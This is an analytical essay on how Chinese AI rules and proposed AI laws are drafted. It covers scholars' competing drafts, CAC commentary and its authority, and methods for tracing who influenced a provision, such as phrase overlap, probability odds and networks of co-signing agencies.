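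The best reason to legislate is that departmental rules are weak. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in Procuratorate Daily, pointed out that courts can use the generative AI measures as evidence of how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding copyright ownership or infringement. Zhi accepts part of this, and wants to raise algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments to a higher legal rank at a suitable time. Zhi therefore disagrees with the drafters mostly about the order in which the work should be done.

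Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University disagrees about what the law should contain. Li wants a restrained law that only regulates, not a complete code of rights and duties, and warns against a "superstition" about grading AI by risk. This criticism applies to all four drafts to some degree, since each treats some categories of AI differently from others.

China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) printed excerpts from the Legal Daily interview, which also included Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school. It ran the two scholars' answers together without attribution, so English readers can easily miss who holds which view. It also left out Zhi's three conditions, the part of the argument that would help readers guess when Zhi might support a law.

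The April articles didn't stop the official work. A month later the State Council called for faster legislation, and the NDRC has repeated the call since. But the Standing Committee has refused to set a date, as one would expect if senior officials shared some of the doubts.

### Do the drafts influence legislation?

Graham Webster, introducing DigiChina's forum on the CASS draft, wrote that scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into legislation and visibly influence the NPC's official draft. Geopolitechs was more sceptical in September 2025. It described an intense academic debate about AI and a cautious government, and thought many of the discussions had little influence on policy.

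The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is a useful test of scholars' influence because scholars had drafted a version long before. A government office asked a team that included Zhou Hanhua of CASS to work on the subject, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The official effort then stalled until the late 2010s, by which time law and technology had changed so much that the draft was no longer suitable. Webster found little of its content in the final law.

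Zhou Hanhua's team worked at official request, but most of its text was still dropped. The public record shows no such request to any of the four AI groups. Closeness to officials is therefore poor evidence that scholars influenced a law's wording. The case also suggests why scholars keep issuing new versions, since a 2023 draft that nobody updated would already be out of date on agents.

This is only one case, though, and its 16-year gap is unusually long. The 2005 draft may also have had effects that don't show in the official law's wording, by helping convince officials that China needed a privacy law or by giving experience to people who later worked on the official one.

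The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Webster was describing Chinese legislation in general and wrote only "sometimes", while Geopolitechs was describing AI policy during a quiet period. Geopolitechs was probably right at the time. Two years after the CASS draft appeared, the state had published no bill, and the CAC was putting its effort into TC260's framework instead. Since then, officials have started working on a law again, and at least one group of scholars has met some of them. Scholars now have a better chance of influencing the text, but there is no evidence yet that any have done so.

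A proper test will be possible once the state publishes its draft. Some matches would be much better evidence than others:

- The best would be Zhejiang's phrase for matching capability, cognition and task (能—智—事适配), which is as distinctive as "deep synthesis" was.
- An annual report on foundation models by a mostly external body would point fairly clearly to CASS.
- A negative list would be weak evidence for CASS, because the NDRC already helps publish one for access to Chinese markets.
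- Zhejiang's proposed compensation fund for victims of AI would also be weak evidence, because China's road traffic law has a similar fund.
- Nanjing's list of high-risk capabilities includes "deep synthesis" and "social mobilization". Both terms were already in the CAC's rules, so here the scholars probably borrowed from the regulator.

The Zhejiang team met the NDRC's task force in July and published the first version of its draft in September. If the official draft resembles it, the NDRC may have taken ideas from the scholars, or the scholars may have written down what they had heard from the NDRC. A version from before the July meeting would help show which happened, but the university has published only later ones.

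## Who writes the official explanations and how to read them

The CAC does not publish the names of its drafters, but many people sign articles explaining its rules. Some work for the regulator, some advise it, and others have only read the text. For most kinds of commentary, a signature is weak evidence that the person helped draft the rule, although a few kinds reveal things about a rule's origins that the rule leaves out.

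### What legal weight commentary has

Most commentary, including ordinary explanatory articles on the CAC's website, has no legal force, whoever wrote it. Under Article 33 of the State Council's procedure for ministries' rules, only the agency that made a rule can formally interpret it. The agency's legal office proposes an interpretation, and the agency approves and publishes it. That interpretation has the same force as the rule.

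Judges can still make some use of other commentary. 2018 guidance from the Supreme People's Court allows them to support their reasoning with legislative materials and widely accepted academic views, but they must base the decision itself on the law.

| Kind | Usual writer | Who approves it | Legal weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal interpretation | The agency's legal office | The agency | Same as the rule |
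| Answers to reporters (答记者问) | Agency staff | The agency | None, but gives the agency's position |
| Expert interpretation (专家解读) | Scholar or institute researcher | The regulator | None |
| Article-by-article handbook (释义) | Often officials who worked on the text | Their office and the publisher | None, but lawyers and judges consult it |
| Court commentary | Usually judges who worked on the document | The court | Not binding, but lower courts pay attention |
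| Institute report | Staff of a body such as CAICT | The institute | None |
| Signed press article | Scholar, lawyer or journalist | The editors | None |
| Independent scholarship | Academics | The journal | None, though a judge may draw on accepted views |

The approval column is the most useful one for working out what the CAC thinks. The CAC decides which expert interpretations to publish, so it presumably has no serious objection to them. A newspaper editor may well print a scholar who disagrees with the regulator. Even if the same professor wrote both kinds of article, only the expert interpretation would be much of a guide to the CAC's views.

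Readers can also easily credit the wrong publisher. In July 2026 Xinhua's website carried at least three articles on the AI companion rule that came from newspapers, and citing them as Xinhua's own position would give them too much authority. Readers can also give a document too little authority because of where they found it. For example, a police website in the city of Fushun hosts a copy of the official answers on the 2023 generative AI measures, and those answers are still official.

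### Answers to reporters

An agency that issues an important rule often publishes a set of questions and answers with it. The speaker is normally an unnamed "relevant official", as in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), which explains a policy document on AI agents. The reporters are unnamed too. They first ask about the background in the Q&As on the CAC's audio and video rule (2019), on generative AI (*《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, 2023), and on agents.

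Officials very probably write both the questions and the answers in advance, with the rule in front of them. In 2023, the answer about the scope of the generative AI measures repeated Article 2 almost word for word. The writer could be the person who drafted the rule, but could equally be someone in the legal or press office.

The answers are better evidence of which agency led the work. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the document on AI agents together, but a CAC official answered the questions. This is a useful clue for policy documents, which lack the order numbers that identify a departmental rule's lead agency. It isn't conclusive, because one agency could handle the publicity for a text that another mostly wrote.

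### The reasons that rules leave out

Much of what officials tell reporters restates the rule. Their answer about the rule's background is usually the one worth reading closely, because it can include political reasons that the legal text leaves out.

Article 1 of the generative AI measures lists four laws as their basis and mentions no Party instruction. In answers to reporters, an official gives carrying out Xi's instructions and the decisions of the Party's Central Committee as the first reason for the measures, and puts the laws third. The official also quotes Xi telling a Politburo meeting that China should value the development of general AI, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks.

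Xi made his remark at the Politburo meeting on 28 April 2023, 17 days after the CAC published its draft, so it can't be the reason the CAC started writing. But it came nearly four weeks before the CAC's leaders approved the measures, and it could help explain why the final text was so much softer. The final Article 3 gives development and security equal weight, a principle missing from the April draft.

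This makes it more likely that a signal from the leadership led to those concessions, although companies and ministries could also have quoted Xi to support changes they already wanted.

Officials gain from presenting their work as obedience, so a mention of Xi alone is weak evidence. They don't always do this, though. In the 2019 answers, the reply on background cites no Party instruction. It starts with the size of the audience, including 759 million users of online video, and then turns to the dangers of "deepfakes" and similar technologies.

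Those answers are blunter than the rule they explain. The rule's provisions refer to deep learning, virtual reality and other new technologies, terms that could also describe a policy on video games. The official named deepfakes and listed political security first among the risks, ahead of national and public security. This is good evidence of what worried the CAC about the technology before it adopted the milder name "deep synthesis".

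Outside experts can show how people expect a rule to work in practice. A week before the companion rule took effect on 15 July, Cui Shuang (2026) reported in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, published in Science and Technology Daily, that two large chatbot services, Doubao and Qwen, would drop their agent features the day the rule came into force. Doubao's notice mentioned only a product adjustment.

Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Cui that the decision was closely connected to the agents' long-term memory and assigned roles. These features can produce sustained emotional interaction, which the rule covers. Users had already made many such agents, so the platforms would have had a lot to check. Sang's explanation fits the date very well, but he was not reported to work for either company, so it is better evidence of how specialists read the rule than of what the companies were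 thinking.

### Judges and the duty of care

Commentary from the Supreme People's Court is unusually good evidence of authorship. After issuing an important document, the court often publishes an article on its "understanding and application" (理解与适用). Judges or court staff who worked on the document usually sign the article. The CAC's rules have no comparable custom.

The court issued its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with Law* on 7 September 2026. Zou Xuegeng, a law scholar, wrote in Guangming Daily that the document clarified how courts should handle face-swapping and voice cloning, among other subjects. David Cowhig (2026) translated the article as *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. "Opinions" is not one of the titles the court reserves for formal judicial interpretations, so judges can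 use the document in their reasoning but can't cite it as the legal basis for a decision.

Explanations from the judges who worked on such a document matter most for open-ended duties, such as a developer's duty of care. A court has to decide what a careful developer would have tested, what warnings it would have given and how quickly it would have responded to complaints. A general sentence about reasonable care doesn't answer these questions, so lower courts will look for whatever guidance the higher court's staff provide.

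Yuan Jiawei and Zhao Peng (2026), in *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发！*, describe two Chinese courts that reached very different conclusions about AI-generated images of the superhero Ultraman, even though the plaintiff was the same and the conduct was very similar. He Bo, who heads CAICT's centre for internet law research, told Yuan and Zhao that lawyers and the industry were also discussing whether AI providers should have to prove that they were not at fault.

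The law already puts that burden on companies for personal data, as Zhang Li of Southwest University of Political Science and Law pointed out in Legal Daily's *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026). He Bo was therefore describing how an existing idea might be extended. Someone who read only the AI rules would not know that anyone was considering this.

He Bo was speaking in a newspaper interview. Without a sign that CAICT or its ministry had adopted the idea, the safest approach is to treat his remarks as a well-informed account of a debate.

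### Who explained the companion rule

Several specialists explained the companion rule in the press around the time it took effect, and the table lists eight of them. Cui Shuang interviewed the first two, Guo quoted the next two, and Legal Daily interviewed the three after that. Xin Yanyan's comments appeared in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The CAC chooses the experts for its own interpretations, but it did not necessarily choose these specialists.

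| Date in 2026 | Commentator | Post | Main point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 July | Sang Jitao | Professor, Beijing Jiaotong University | Agents built for tasks fall outside the rule |
| 8 July | Huang Wenhong | Deputy director of a software institute, China Center for Information Industry Development | Platforms will have to vet agents that users create |
| 15 July | Chen Liang | Dean of the AI law school, Southwest University of Political Science and Law | Companies will move towards healthier products |
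| 15 July | Fan Kefeng | Vice-president, CESI | Standards and sandbox testing should follow |
| 31 July | Zhang Li | Law professor, Southwest University of Political Science and Law | Safety and privacy belong in the design stage |
| 31 July | Huang Yinxu | Associate professor of law, Renmin University | Different settings need more detailed rules |
| 31 July | Wang Fei | Lawyer, Jingdu Law Firm | Each kind of data use should need its own permission |
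| 8 August | Xin Yanyan | Researcher, Fudan University | Institutions should guard against artificial intimacy |

Most of these articles discuss what should happen next. Fan and Huang Yinxu, for example, both wanted more standards. Such recommendations are common in Chinese commentary on new rules, and they make the articles more useful for predicting standards than for finding drafters.

Legal Daily returned to the subject on 26 November with three articles. Its website posted them within about three minutes of each other, so the editors had evidently planned them as a set. Chen Zihan (2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, described the rule as a move from regulating content to regulating relationships. Each message from an AI companion may be harmless, but thousands of them can add up to manipulation, so regulators have to look at a product's design.

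The other two articles dealt with what the rule leaves unfinished. Cui Jingzi (2026), in *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*, wanted providers to disclose a service's limits and important charges, in addition to telling users that they are talking to a machine. Cui also wanted users to be able to adjust the features that strengthen the emotional bond. Ma Yufei (2026), in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接*, asked how to turn a ban on excessive flattery of users into something engineers can measure. Ma also asked which company a standard should apply to, since different companies may train the model, adapt it, run the service and make the device.

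Ma's question about flattery may turn out to be the most important. The people who write the test will decide how agreeable a chatbot may be, just as TC260's drafters decided how much bad training data was tolerable. If they borrow a measure from a commentator, someone who interpreted the rule but had no part in drafting it will influence how it is applied.

Academic journals allow more criticism. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticized the rule's definitions and said it was unclear which companies the rule regulates. They also thought its way of identifying vulnerable users was too simple and should take account of mental health. They would instead separate the duties of direct and indirect providers and require a risk assessment in advance.

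### Comparing the commentators on two rules

There is good reason to doubt that someone who signed the CAC's expert interpretations of both the 2023 generative AI measures and the 2026 companion rule is especially likely to have worked on the rules themselves, although comparing the signatories is an obvious way to look for insiders.

Different CAC bureaus seem to have led the drafting of the two rules. If each bureau chose commentators from its own advisers, the two rules should have fairly different commentators. A scholar who commented on both rules is more likely to have a standing relationship with the CAC as a whole, perhaps as a legal adviser or as a reliable writer its publicity staff know.

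The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the CAC picks its commentators than of who wrote either rule. A large overlap would suggest that somebody chooses them centrally. A small overlap would be harder to interpret, because the rules cover different subjects and call for different specialists anyway.

### The scale of authority

Foreign analysts of Chinese politics have long sorted Chinese texts by how closely they represent the leadership. Paul Godwin and Alice Miller explained the practice in a 2013 study of how Beijing issues warnings, and Michael Swaine used a three-level version in many articles on Chinese foreign policy:

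- An authoritative source speaks for an institution. Examples are a ministry's statement and an editorial in *People's Daily*.
- A semi-authoritative source (some analysts say "quasi-authoritative") has an institution's backing but does not formally state its position. The usual example is an article in *People's Daily* under a collective pseudonym.
- A non-authoritative source gives its author's own view, even if the author is important or the newspaper belongs to the Party.

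The opinion menu of People's Daily Online (2026) lists editorials (社论) first and "this paper's commentator" (本报评论员) second. It then lists bylines such as Ren Zhongping (任仲平) and Zhong Sheng (钟声), which look like personal names but are pseudonyms for groups of writers.

The CAC's answers about AI agents are authoritative for the CAC, because an official gave them on the agency's behalf and the agency published them. The NDRC and MIIT also issued the underlying document, but a CAC official doesn't automatically speak for them. A careful reader would look for separate statements from those two agencies before assuming that they agreed on every point.

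*给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (Dong Bihui, 2026) is a commentary on the companion rule in Zhejiang Daily, the newspaper of the province's Party committee. Its authority is harder to judge. An unsigned "commentator" article would represent the newspaper's view, but Dong signed this one as a staff commentator, which makes it look more like an individual's opinion. It is semi-authoritative at most, and only as a guide to provincial opinion. Dong mainly worried about addiction, citing a survey of more than 40,000 pupils in the city of Wenzhou in which about 13 percent of teenagers used AI so much that it disrupted their lives. A Hangzhou website reprinted the commentary in its lifestyle section.

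Zou's article on AI and the Cybersecurity Law has the least authority, though it looks the most impressive. It appeared in Guangming Daily, which belongs to the Party's Central Committee. The Party journal *Qiushi* reprinted it, according to Cowhig, and so did People's Daily Online. But Zou signed it as an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, so it is non-authoritative. The reprints suggest that several editors found the article sound and useful, but they don't make Zou's reading of the law the Central Committee's position.

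Expert interpretations belong in the middle category. The CAC selects and publishes them, but scholars sign them, which lets the regulator promote an argument without committing itself to every sentence. Articles in the CAC's own magazine have much the same status. 网络传播 (2017) describes its editors' task as publicising and interpreting the intentions of the Party's leading group on cybersecurity, whose office was the CAC.

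A publication's rank can mislead a reader who doesn't check the byline. For example, the website carrying Banyuetan's *防风险，AI要有伦理边界* (2026), an article on AI ethics, has a line at the top stating that Xinhua runs the magazine on behalf of the Party's Propaganda Department. That is a reason to expect the article to stay within the Party's line, but it doesn't make the article a statement of policy. China Daily more helpfully added a note to Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin's views on the AI law, stating that they were not necessarily the newspaper's.

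The scale has limits when applied to AI rules. Analysts developed it to work out what the leadership as a whole intended towards other countries, but most AI rules come from particular agencies that may disagree. A reader therefore has to work out whose position a text expresses, as well as how firmly it is expressed.

The other limit is that an agency's answers are authoritative but mostly repeat the rule. The best explanation of why the algorithm rule protects delivery workers came from anonymous advisers, who had no authority to speak for anyone.

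Sheehan distinguishes state media articles that prepare the ground for a policy from those that explain it afterwards. Before a rule exists, a signed article with little authority may be an early sign of an idea officials are considering, or it may only reflect one scholar's preoccupation. Sheehan counts mentions in state newspapers as a rough measure of the Party's interest, which is safer than relying on a single article.

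### From commentator to drafter

The people who explain a rule sometimes wrote it, but not always. A regulator might naturally ask the person who worked on a difficult provision to explain it. It may also want a specialist who can answer technical objections, a famous professor whose support will reassure companies, or a loyal one who won't criticize the rule.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 outside experts advise on a rule and ten of them write parts of it. The CAC then asks three of the ten writers and six of the other 90 experts to explain the rule. A writer is four and a half times as likely to be asked as one of the other advisers, so a signed interpretation is evidence that the expert helped draft the rule. But six of the nine commentators wrote none of it, and seven of the ten writers were not asked to explain it.

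The press comments on the companion rule are an even worse guide to who drafted it. The CAC drafted the rule, according to its notice on the draft, but nobody in the table works for the CAC or one of its institutes. Fan's institute and Huang Wenhong's both belong to MIIT, so a reader who inferred the drafters from the commentators would probably conclude that MIIT had led the work. Newspapers, unlike the CAC, choose commentators for their own reasons, so this isn't a fair test of expert interpretations, but it is a good reason not to substitute press quotations for them.

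Legal Affairs Reference may have chosen to interview Xin Yanyan about the companion rule because Xin had already published *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), a comparison of the CAC's draft with laws in New York and California. Xin argued that the American laws leave the relationship largely to the user and intervene mainly over suicide and self-harm, while China tries to build social values into the product.

A national social science grant on AI content and young people funded Xin's research. Such grants show that officials consider a subject important, but they aren't evidence that the CAC asked for the research or used it.

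A newspaper's ties to a regulator can also be mistaken for a commentator's. Legal Daily helped host a June 2025 forum co-organised by two CAC bureaus, according to BNU Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws* (2025). One of them was the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, which appears to have drafted the CAC's first two AI rules. Although the newspaper evidently knows the regulator well, a professor it interviews may not.

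Early access to the text would be better evidence, and a long, detailed interpretation published on the day a rule comes out suggests that its author had it. The CAC released the companion rule on 10 April, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The comments in the table date from July and August, so anyone could have written them from the published version. Even an author with early access may only have received the finished text a week in advance and been asked to write a 1,500-word commentary.

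The best evidence that a commentator helped draft a rule would be a detail that nobody could learn from the draft and the final rule. The commentator might describe an option that the drafters rejected, name the agency that objected to a clause, or explain an odd phrase by what happened at a meeting. None of the comments in the newspaper reports includes such a detail, and the reports don't describe any of the speakers as having taken part in the drafting. Criticism of a rule, such as Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin's, is weak evidence against a drafting role, because an adviser who lost an argument during drafting may well repeat it in a journal.

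Scholars who don't mention a drafting role may still have had one, since those who want the regulator to invite them again have good reason to be discreet. The CAC's own officials don't normally sign expert interpretations.

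## Combining the evidence into a map of authors

Most lists of Chinese AI rules name the issuer but not the drafter. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) gives each rule's date, title, issuing body and description, but has no field for drafters. CSET's translation of an industrial policy, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, has an "Authors" field, but it lists the ministries that issued the document. A database built from such fields would count every co-issuer as a drafter.

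### What each entry needs

A more useful record has one row for each link between a person or body and a document. The row gives the role, the date, the source and a grade for the evidence. These six rows show how it would work for some of the rules since 2021:

| Who | Document or part | Role | Date | Source | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAC | Companion rule, draft | Drafted | Dec 2025 | CAC's notice | Named drafter |
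| Magazine *Renwu* | Algorithm rule, delivery workers | Influenced | Sep 2020 | Advisers' accounts | First-hand account |
| SAMR | Algorithm rule, competition clause | Influenced | Late 2021 | New signature and matching clause | Official trace |
| Tencent Research Institute | Deep synthesis rule, title | Influenced | May 2020 | Its report | Distinctive wording |
| Zhejiang University team | National AI law | May have influenced | Jul 2026 | Press report of a meeting | Access |
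| Liu Deliang | Algorithm registry | May have influenced | 2016 | Remarks at a forum | Similar wording or idea |

The grades run from strongest to weakest:

- Named drafter: the issuer or the document itself identifies who drafted it, as the front matter of many standards does.
- First-hand account: somebody who took part explains where a particular provision came from.
- Official trace: an order number, an address for comments, or a new co-issuer whose remit closely matches a new clause.
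- Distinctive wording: an unusual term appears earlier in one identifiable place.
- Access: a person advises the regulator, meets the drafters or signs an official interpretation.
- Similar wording or idea: the texts resemble each other, but there is no known contact.

This ranking grades kinds of evidence, so a particular piece of evidence can be more convincing than another with a higher grade. For example, a postal address has a higher grade than the phrase "deep synthesis", but the phrase is more convincing evidence that Tencent had influence than the address is that a bureau did the drafting.

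The grade also applies only to the role in its row. SAMR's signature proves that it issued the algorithm rule, so that link should have a separate row with a top grade. If the two roles shared a row, SAMR's probable influence on the competition clause would look certain too.

Three more columns would prevent many mistakes. One is for rival explanations, such as the many companies and ministries that wanted the research exemption in the generative AI measures. Another is for the original source, which is often not the article where the researcher found the claim. The last is for searches that found nothing, so that readers don't mistake a link nobody has looked for with evidence that there was no influence.

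### Measuring shared wording

Comparing texts by eye is slow, and readers tend to notice the matches they hoped to find. A simple alternative is to calculate containment, the share of a provision's short phrases that also occur in an earlier text.

Suppose a provision has 20 short phrases and 12 of them also appear in a scholar's draft. Containment is 12 divided by 20, or 60 percent. But suppose 8 of the 12 are stock legal wording, such as "in accordance with the law", and the provision has no other stock phrases. Those 8 should come out of both numbers. That leaves 12 distinctive phrases, of which 4 match, so containment falls to 33 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

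Before looking at the matches, the researcher should decide which phrases are stock. A reasonable test is whether a phrase appears in many earlier rules on unrelated subjects.

How a program splits the text also matters. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so programs often count overlapping runs of characters instead. The CAC's phrase for services that can sway opinion or mobilise people, 舆论属性或者社会动员能力, has 12 characters, so a program that counts runs of five would record eight matches when a drafter had copied one phrase.

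Long texts also match more by chance. Zhejiang's 99-article draft contains far more text that could match a phrase in an official law than Nanjing's 13 pages. The researcher can check for chance matches by comparing the provision with texts of similar length that could not have been its source. If one of those texts also contains 3 of the 12 distinctive phrases, the scholar's 4 are very weak evidence of borrowing.

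Containment misses paraphrase, which is how a careful official would probably borrow an idea. Other methods can find passages worth reading. *MAIR* (2021) used text mining to link research articles on explainable AI with government strategies and regulations. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) paired Chinese AI policies from 1980 to 2024 in three ways: successive documents from the same agency, chains of republished documents, and documents with similar embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning). A classifier then labelled how policy had changed within each pair.

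In the republication chains, an agency that reposts another agency's document has 100 percent overlap with it but may not have written any of it. Provincial documents accounted for the vast majority of the pairs in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, and the classifier found directional changes less often among them than among central ones. If provinces mostly carry out central policy, finding the same sentence in 30 provincial plans adds very little evidence about who wrote it beyond finding it in the national plan they followed.

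Even a high score on distinctive phrases can't show who copied whom, or whether both texts copied a third.

### Turning clues into odds

To estimate the probability that the scholar influenced the provision, a researcher has to ask how much more likely the overlap would be if the scholar had influenced it than if they hadn't. An overlap of 33 percent doesn't mean there is a 33 percent chance of influence.

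Here is an example with invented figures. Before reading the notice on a draft rule, a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain bureau led the drafting, which is odds of 1 to 4. The notice directs comments to that bureau, and the researcher judges this six times as likely if the bureau led than if it didn't. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 4, which is 6 chances in 10, or 60 percent.

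The general rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if the claim is true ÷ chance of the clue if it is false)

The answer depends heavily on guesses. If the clue is only three times as likely, rather than six, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43 percent. The starting odds matter just as much. The CAC has over a dozen bureaus, so a researcher with no other information might begin at 1 to 12, and the same factor of six would give only 33 percent. Publishing that range is more honest than publishing a single figure. The calculation is still useful, because two people who disagree about a bureau can find out whether they disagree about the starting odds or the clue.

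Suppose a newspaper then reports that the bureau in the first example led the drafting. If the reporter only read the address in the notice, then once we know the address, the article is equally likely whether or not the bureau led. Its factor is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 60 percent. Multiplying by six again would wrongly raise the odds to 36 to 4, or 90 percent. If the reporter had also spoken to an official, the article would contain some new information. The factor would then be how much likelier the article is if the bureau led than if it didn't, given the address. That might be two, which would give odds of 12 to 4, or 75 percent.

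This mistake is easy to make with real sources. Chun and colleagues describe Chinese AI rules as the product of an iterative process involving mid-level officials, academics and companies, among others. They cite Sheehan for this description, so it is not independent support for Sheehan's account. The column for original sources is there to catch such cases. Rows with the same original source should together contribute only one factor.

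The probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If only one bureau can have led work on a rule, three bureaus can't each have a 60 percent chance of having led it. But probabilities of influence can add up to more than 100 percent, because a magazine, the State Council and a group of scholars can all have influenced the same clause.

### Networks of joint signatures

Several researchers have tried to map relations between Chinese agencies on a much larger scale by tracking which ones sign documents together. In these networks, each agency is a point, and each joint document adds a line between every pair of agencies that signed it.

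Most of this research covers science and technology policy rather than AI. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The dynamics of policy coordination*, collected 8,318 central government documents from 1978 to 2019, of which 1,799 had more than one signatory. They adjusted the network of co-signing agencies for each agency's rank and for the number of signatories. Coordination grew steadily, with ministries under the State Council leading and other kinds of agencies supporting them. They distinguish coordination that superiors order from coordination that grows out of trust and shared goals, and consider the ordered kind dominant so far.

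Yang and Khalid (2023), in *Do policy coordination dynamics matter?*, report much the same findings for 1978 to 2020. Their method and data are so similar that the two papers should count as roughly one piece of evidence. They report 1,923 joint documents, but the totals for their three periods add up to 1,737. The paper is still useful because it gives its formulas in full.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From contributors to boundary spanners*, studied which agencies acted as brokers between others in 536 jointly issued innovation policies from 1980 to 2019. They found a few key players and many supporters. Over time, science agencies and economic agencies both became more likely to connect agencies outside their own group.

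*Patterns of artificial intelligence policies in China* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to this subject. The researchers examined a sample of 248 AI policies, 36 from national agencies and 212 from regional ones. They found weak cooperation among the national agencies and very little among the regional ones. Regional governments cited national policies, but ideas did not seem to pass from regional governments to national agencies.

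The national part of that sample is small, and the study is too early to include the companion rule or the ethics measures. The finding about ideas travelling upwards also depends on citations. A province has to show that it is following national policy, but a ministry doesn't need to cite the city whose experiment it copied. If Hangzhou's AI regulation influences the national law, that influence probably won't show up in a citation network.

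### Why a central position is not power

The formulas in Yang and Khalid can be applied to the CAC's four numbered AI orders. Yang and Khalid measure the tie between two agencies by adding 1/(*n* − 1) for every document both signed, where *n* is the number of signatories. A document with three signatories adds 1/2 to each pair's tie, while one with seven adds 1/6. This keeps documents with many signatories from dominating the network.

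They also divide one unit of credit for each document among its signatories according to their order. With *N* signatories, the agency in position *i* receives:

(1/*i*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*)

The results for the four orders are:

| Agency | Orders signed | Tie with the CAC | Total credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAC | 4 | – | 1.85 |
| MIIT | 4 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Public Security | 4 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
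| NDRC | 2 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| SAMR | 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Education | 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Science and Technology | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| NRTA | 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The CAC led all four orders, but judged by ties alone, the CAC, MIIT and the police ministry are equally central. All three signed every order, so each pair has the same tie.

The credit formula does better, since it puts the CAC well ahead. But it comes from research on scientific papers, where the order of names often reflects how much each person did. These rules list the agencies after the CAC in the State Council's usual order of departments. The formula therefore gives the education ministry more credit than MIIT for the generative AI measures because education comes earlier in that list. SAMR gets the smallest share of credit for the algorithm rule, although it is the co-issuer with the best evidence of having influenced a particular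 clause.

Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though nobody announced this role. Sheehan notes that the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. But the usual signing order would put the NDRC second whenever it signed alongside these agencies, so its position adds little evidence of a coordinating role. The fact that it signed rules in 2023 and 2026 is stronger evidence, because it had signed neither of the CAC's first two AI rules. However, it did not sign the 2025 labelling measures.

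The most powerful bodies may not appear in the network. Sheehan notes that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Party commission that the CAC serves. Bodies at that level don't co-sign the CAC's orders, so they have no ties in a network built from signatures.

Superiors can also give an agency its central position. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Where you are matters*, built a network from 1,243 joint tasks that the State Council assigned to central agencies. Between 2005 and 2020, agencies near the centre of the network were less likely to be abolished, and agencies that were already strong benefited most. This is decent evidence that a central position helps an agency, but the State Council may give more joint tasks to agencies it already values. An agency's survival also doesn't show that it got its wording into a rule.

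Researchers still sometimes equate an agency's position in the network with control. *Promoting the development of ethnic medicine in China* describes four departments as having "stronger control over the other nodes" because they scored highly on a measure of how close each agency is to the rest. The measure only shows that these departments can reach others through few steps. Sun and Cao (2018) are more careful in *The evolving relations between government agencies of innovation policymaking in emerging economies*, treating the concentration of power as one of three mechanisms that change relations between agencies.

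Networks also don't transfer well from one policy area to another. Yang and Khalid found the finance ministry at the core of science policy, probably because it controls money, but Sheehan writes that the same ministry has little direct involvement in AI policy.

### How the record can mislead

The biggest gap in the evidence is the ministries' internal files. Without them, people who publish are overrepresented. Tencent's think tank and university professors leave many public records, whereas an official who rewrote half a rule may leave none. More searching won't fix this, and ranking people by how many rows they have would be a mistake.

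Some of the listed names are honorary. A likely example is the property platform named among the drafters of a standard on children's use of AI. Its row should record that it was listed as a drafter and mark its contribution as unknown.

Reorganisations cause a different problem. Yang and Khalid replaced agencies' old names with current ones, which is sensible for following an agency over 40 years but credits today's ministry with its predecessor's work. An agency's responsibilities can also change while its name stays the same. In 2023 the science ministry became the office of a new Party commission and gave up some of its peripheral work. Sheehan says the ministry had led the early push for ethics reviews, but MIIT led the final AI measures. A record of only the final issuers would omit the science ministry's earlier role.

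Officials also move between agencies. The National Data Administration, created in 2023, took over some of the CAC's power over data, and its first director came from the CAC. Each row should therefore give the person's post on the date of the document. Otherwise, a CAC rule the director worked on would be listed under an agency that did not exist at the time.

Translation can remove the best clues to who wrote a rule. Chun and colleagues describe the deep synthesis rule as regulations on "AI-generated deepfakes", which is clear English but drops "deep synthesis", the term that points to Tencent. Researchers should measure overlap in the Chinese originals, because two translators may use different English for the same phrase. They also need a list of alternative names. CSET gives both the CAC's Party name and its state name, and a program that treated these as two agencies would divide the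 CAC's work between them.

Survivorship bias affects almost everything in the record. Researchers trace provisions that made it into a rule, so they rarely study the proposals that officials rejected. A scholar who succeeded once in 50 attempts may look as influential as one who succeeded once in two. Documents also disappear from websites. Regular monitoring helps, and China AI Bulletin, a fortnightly newsletter from the Safe AI Forum, follows government filings and standards as they come out. The record should still link to a saved copy of the original document.

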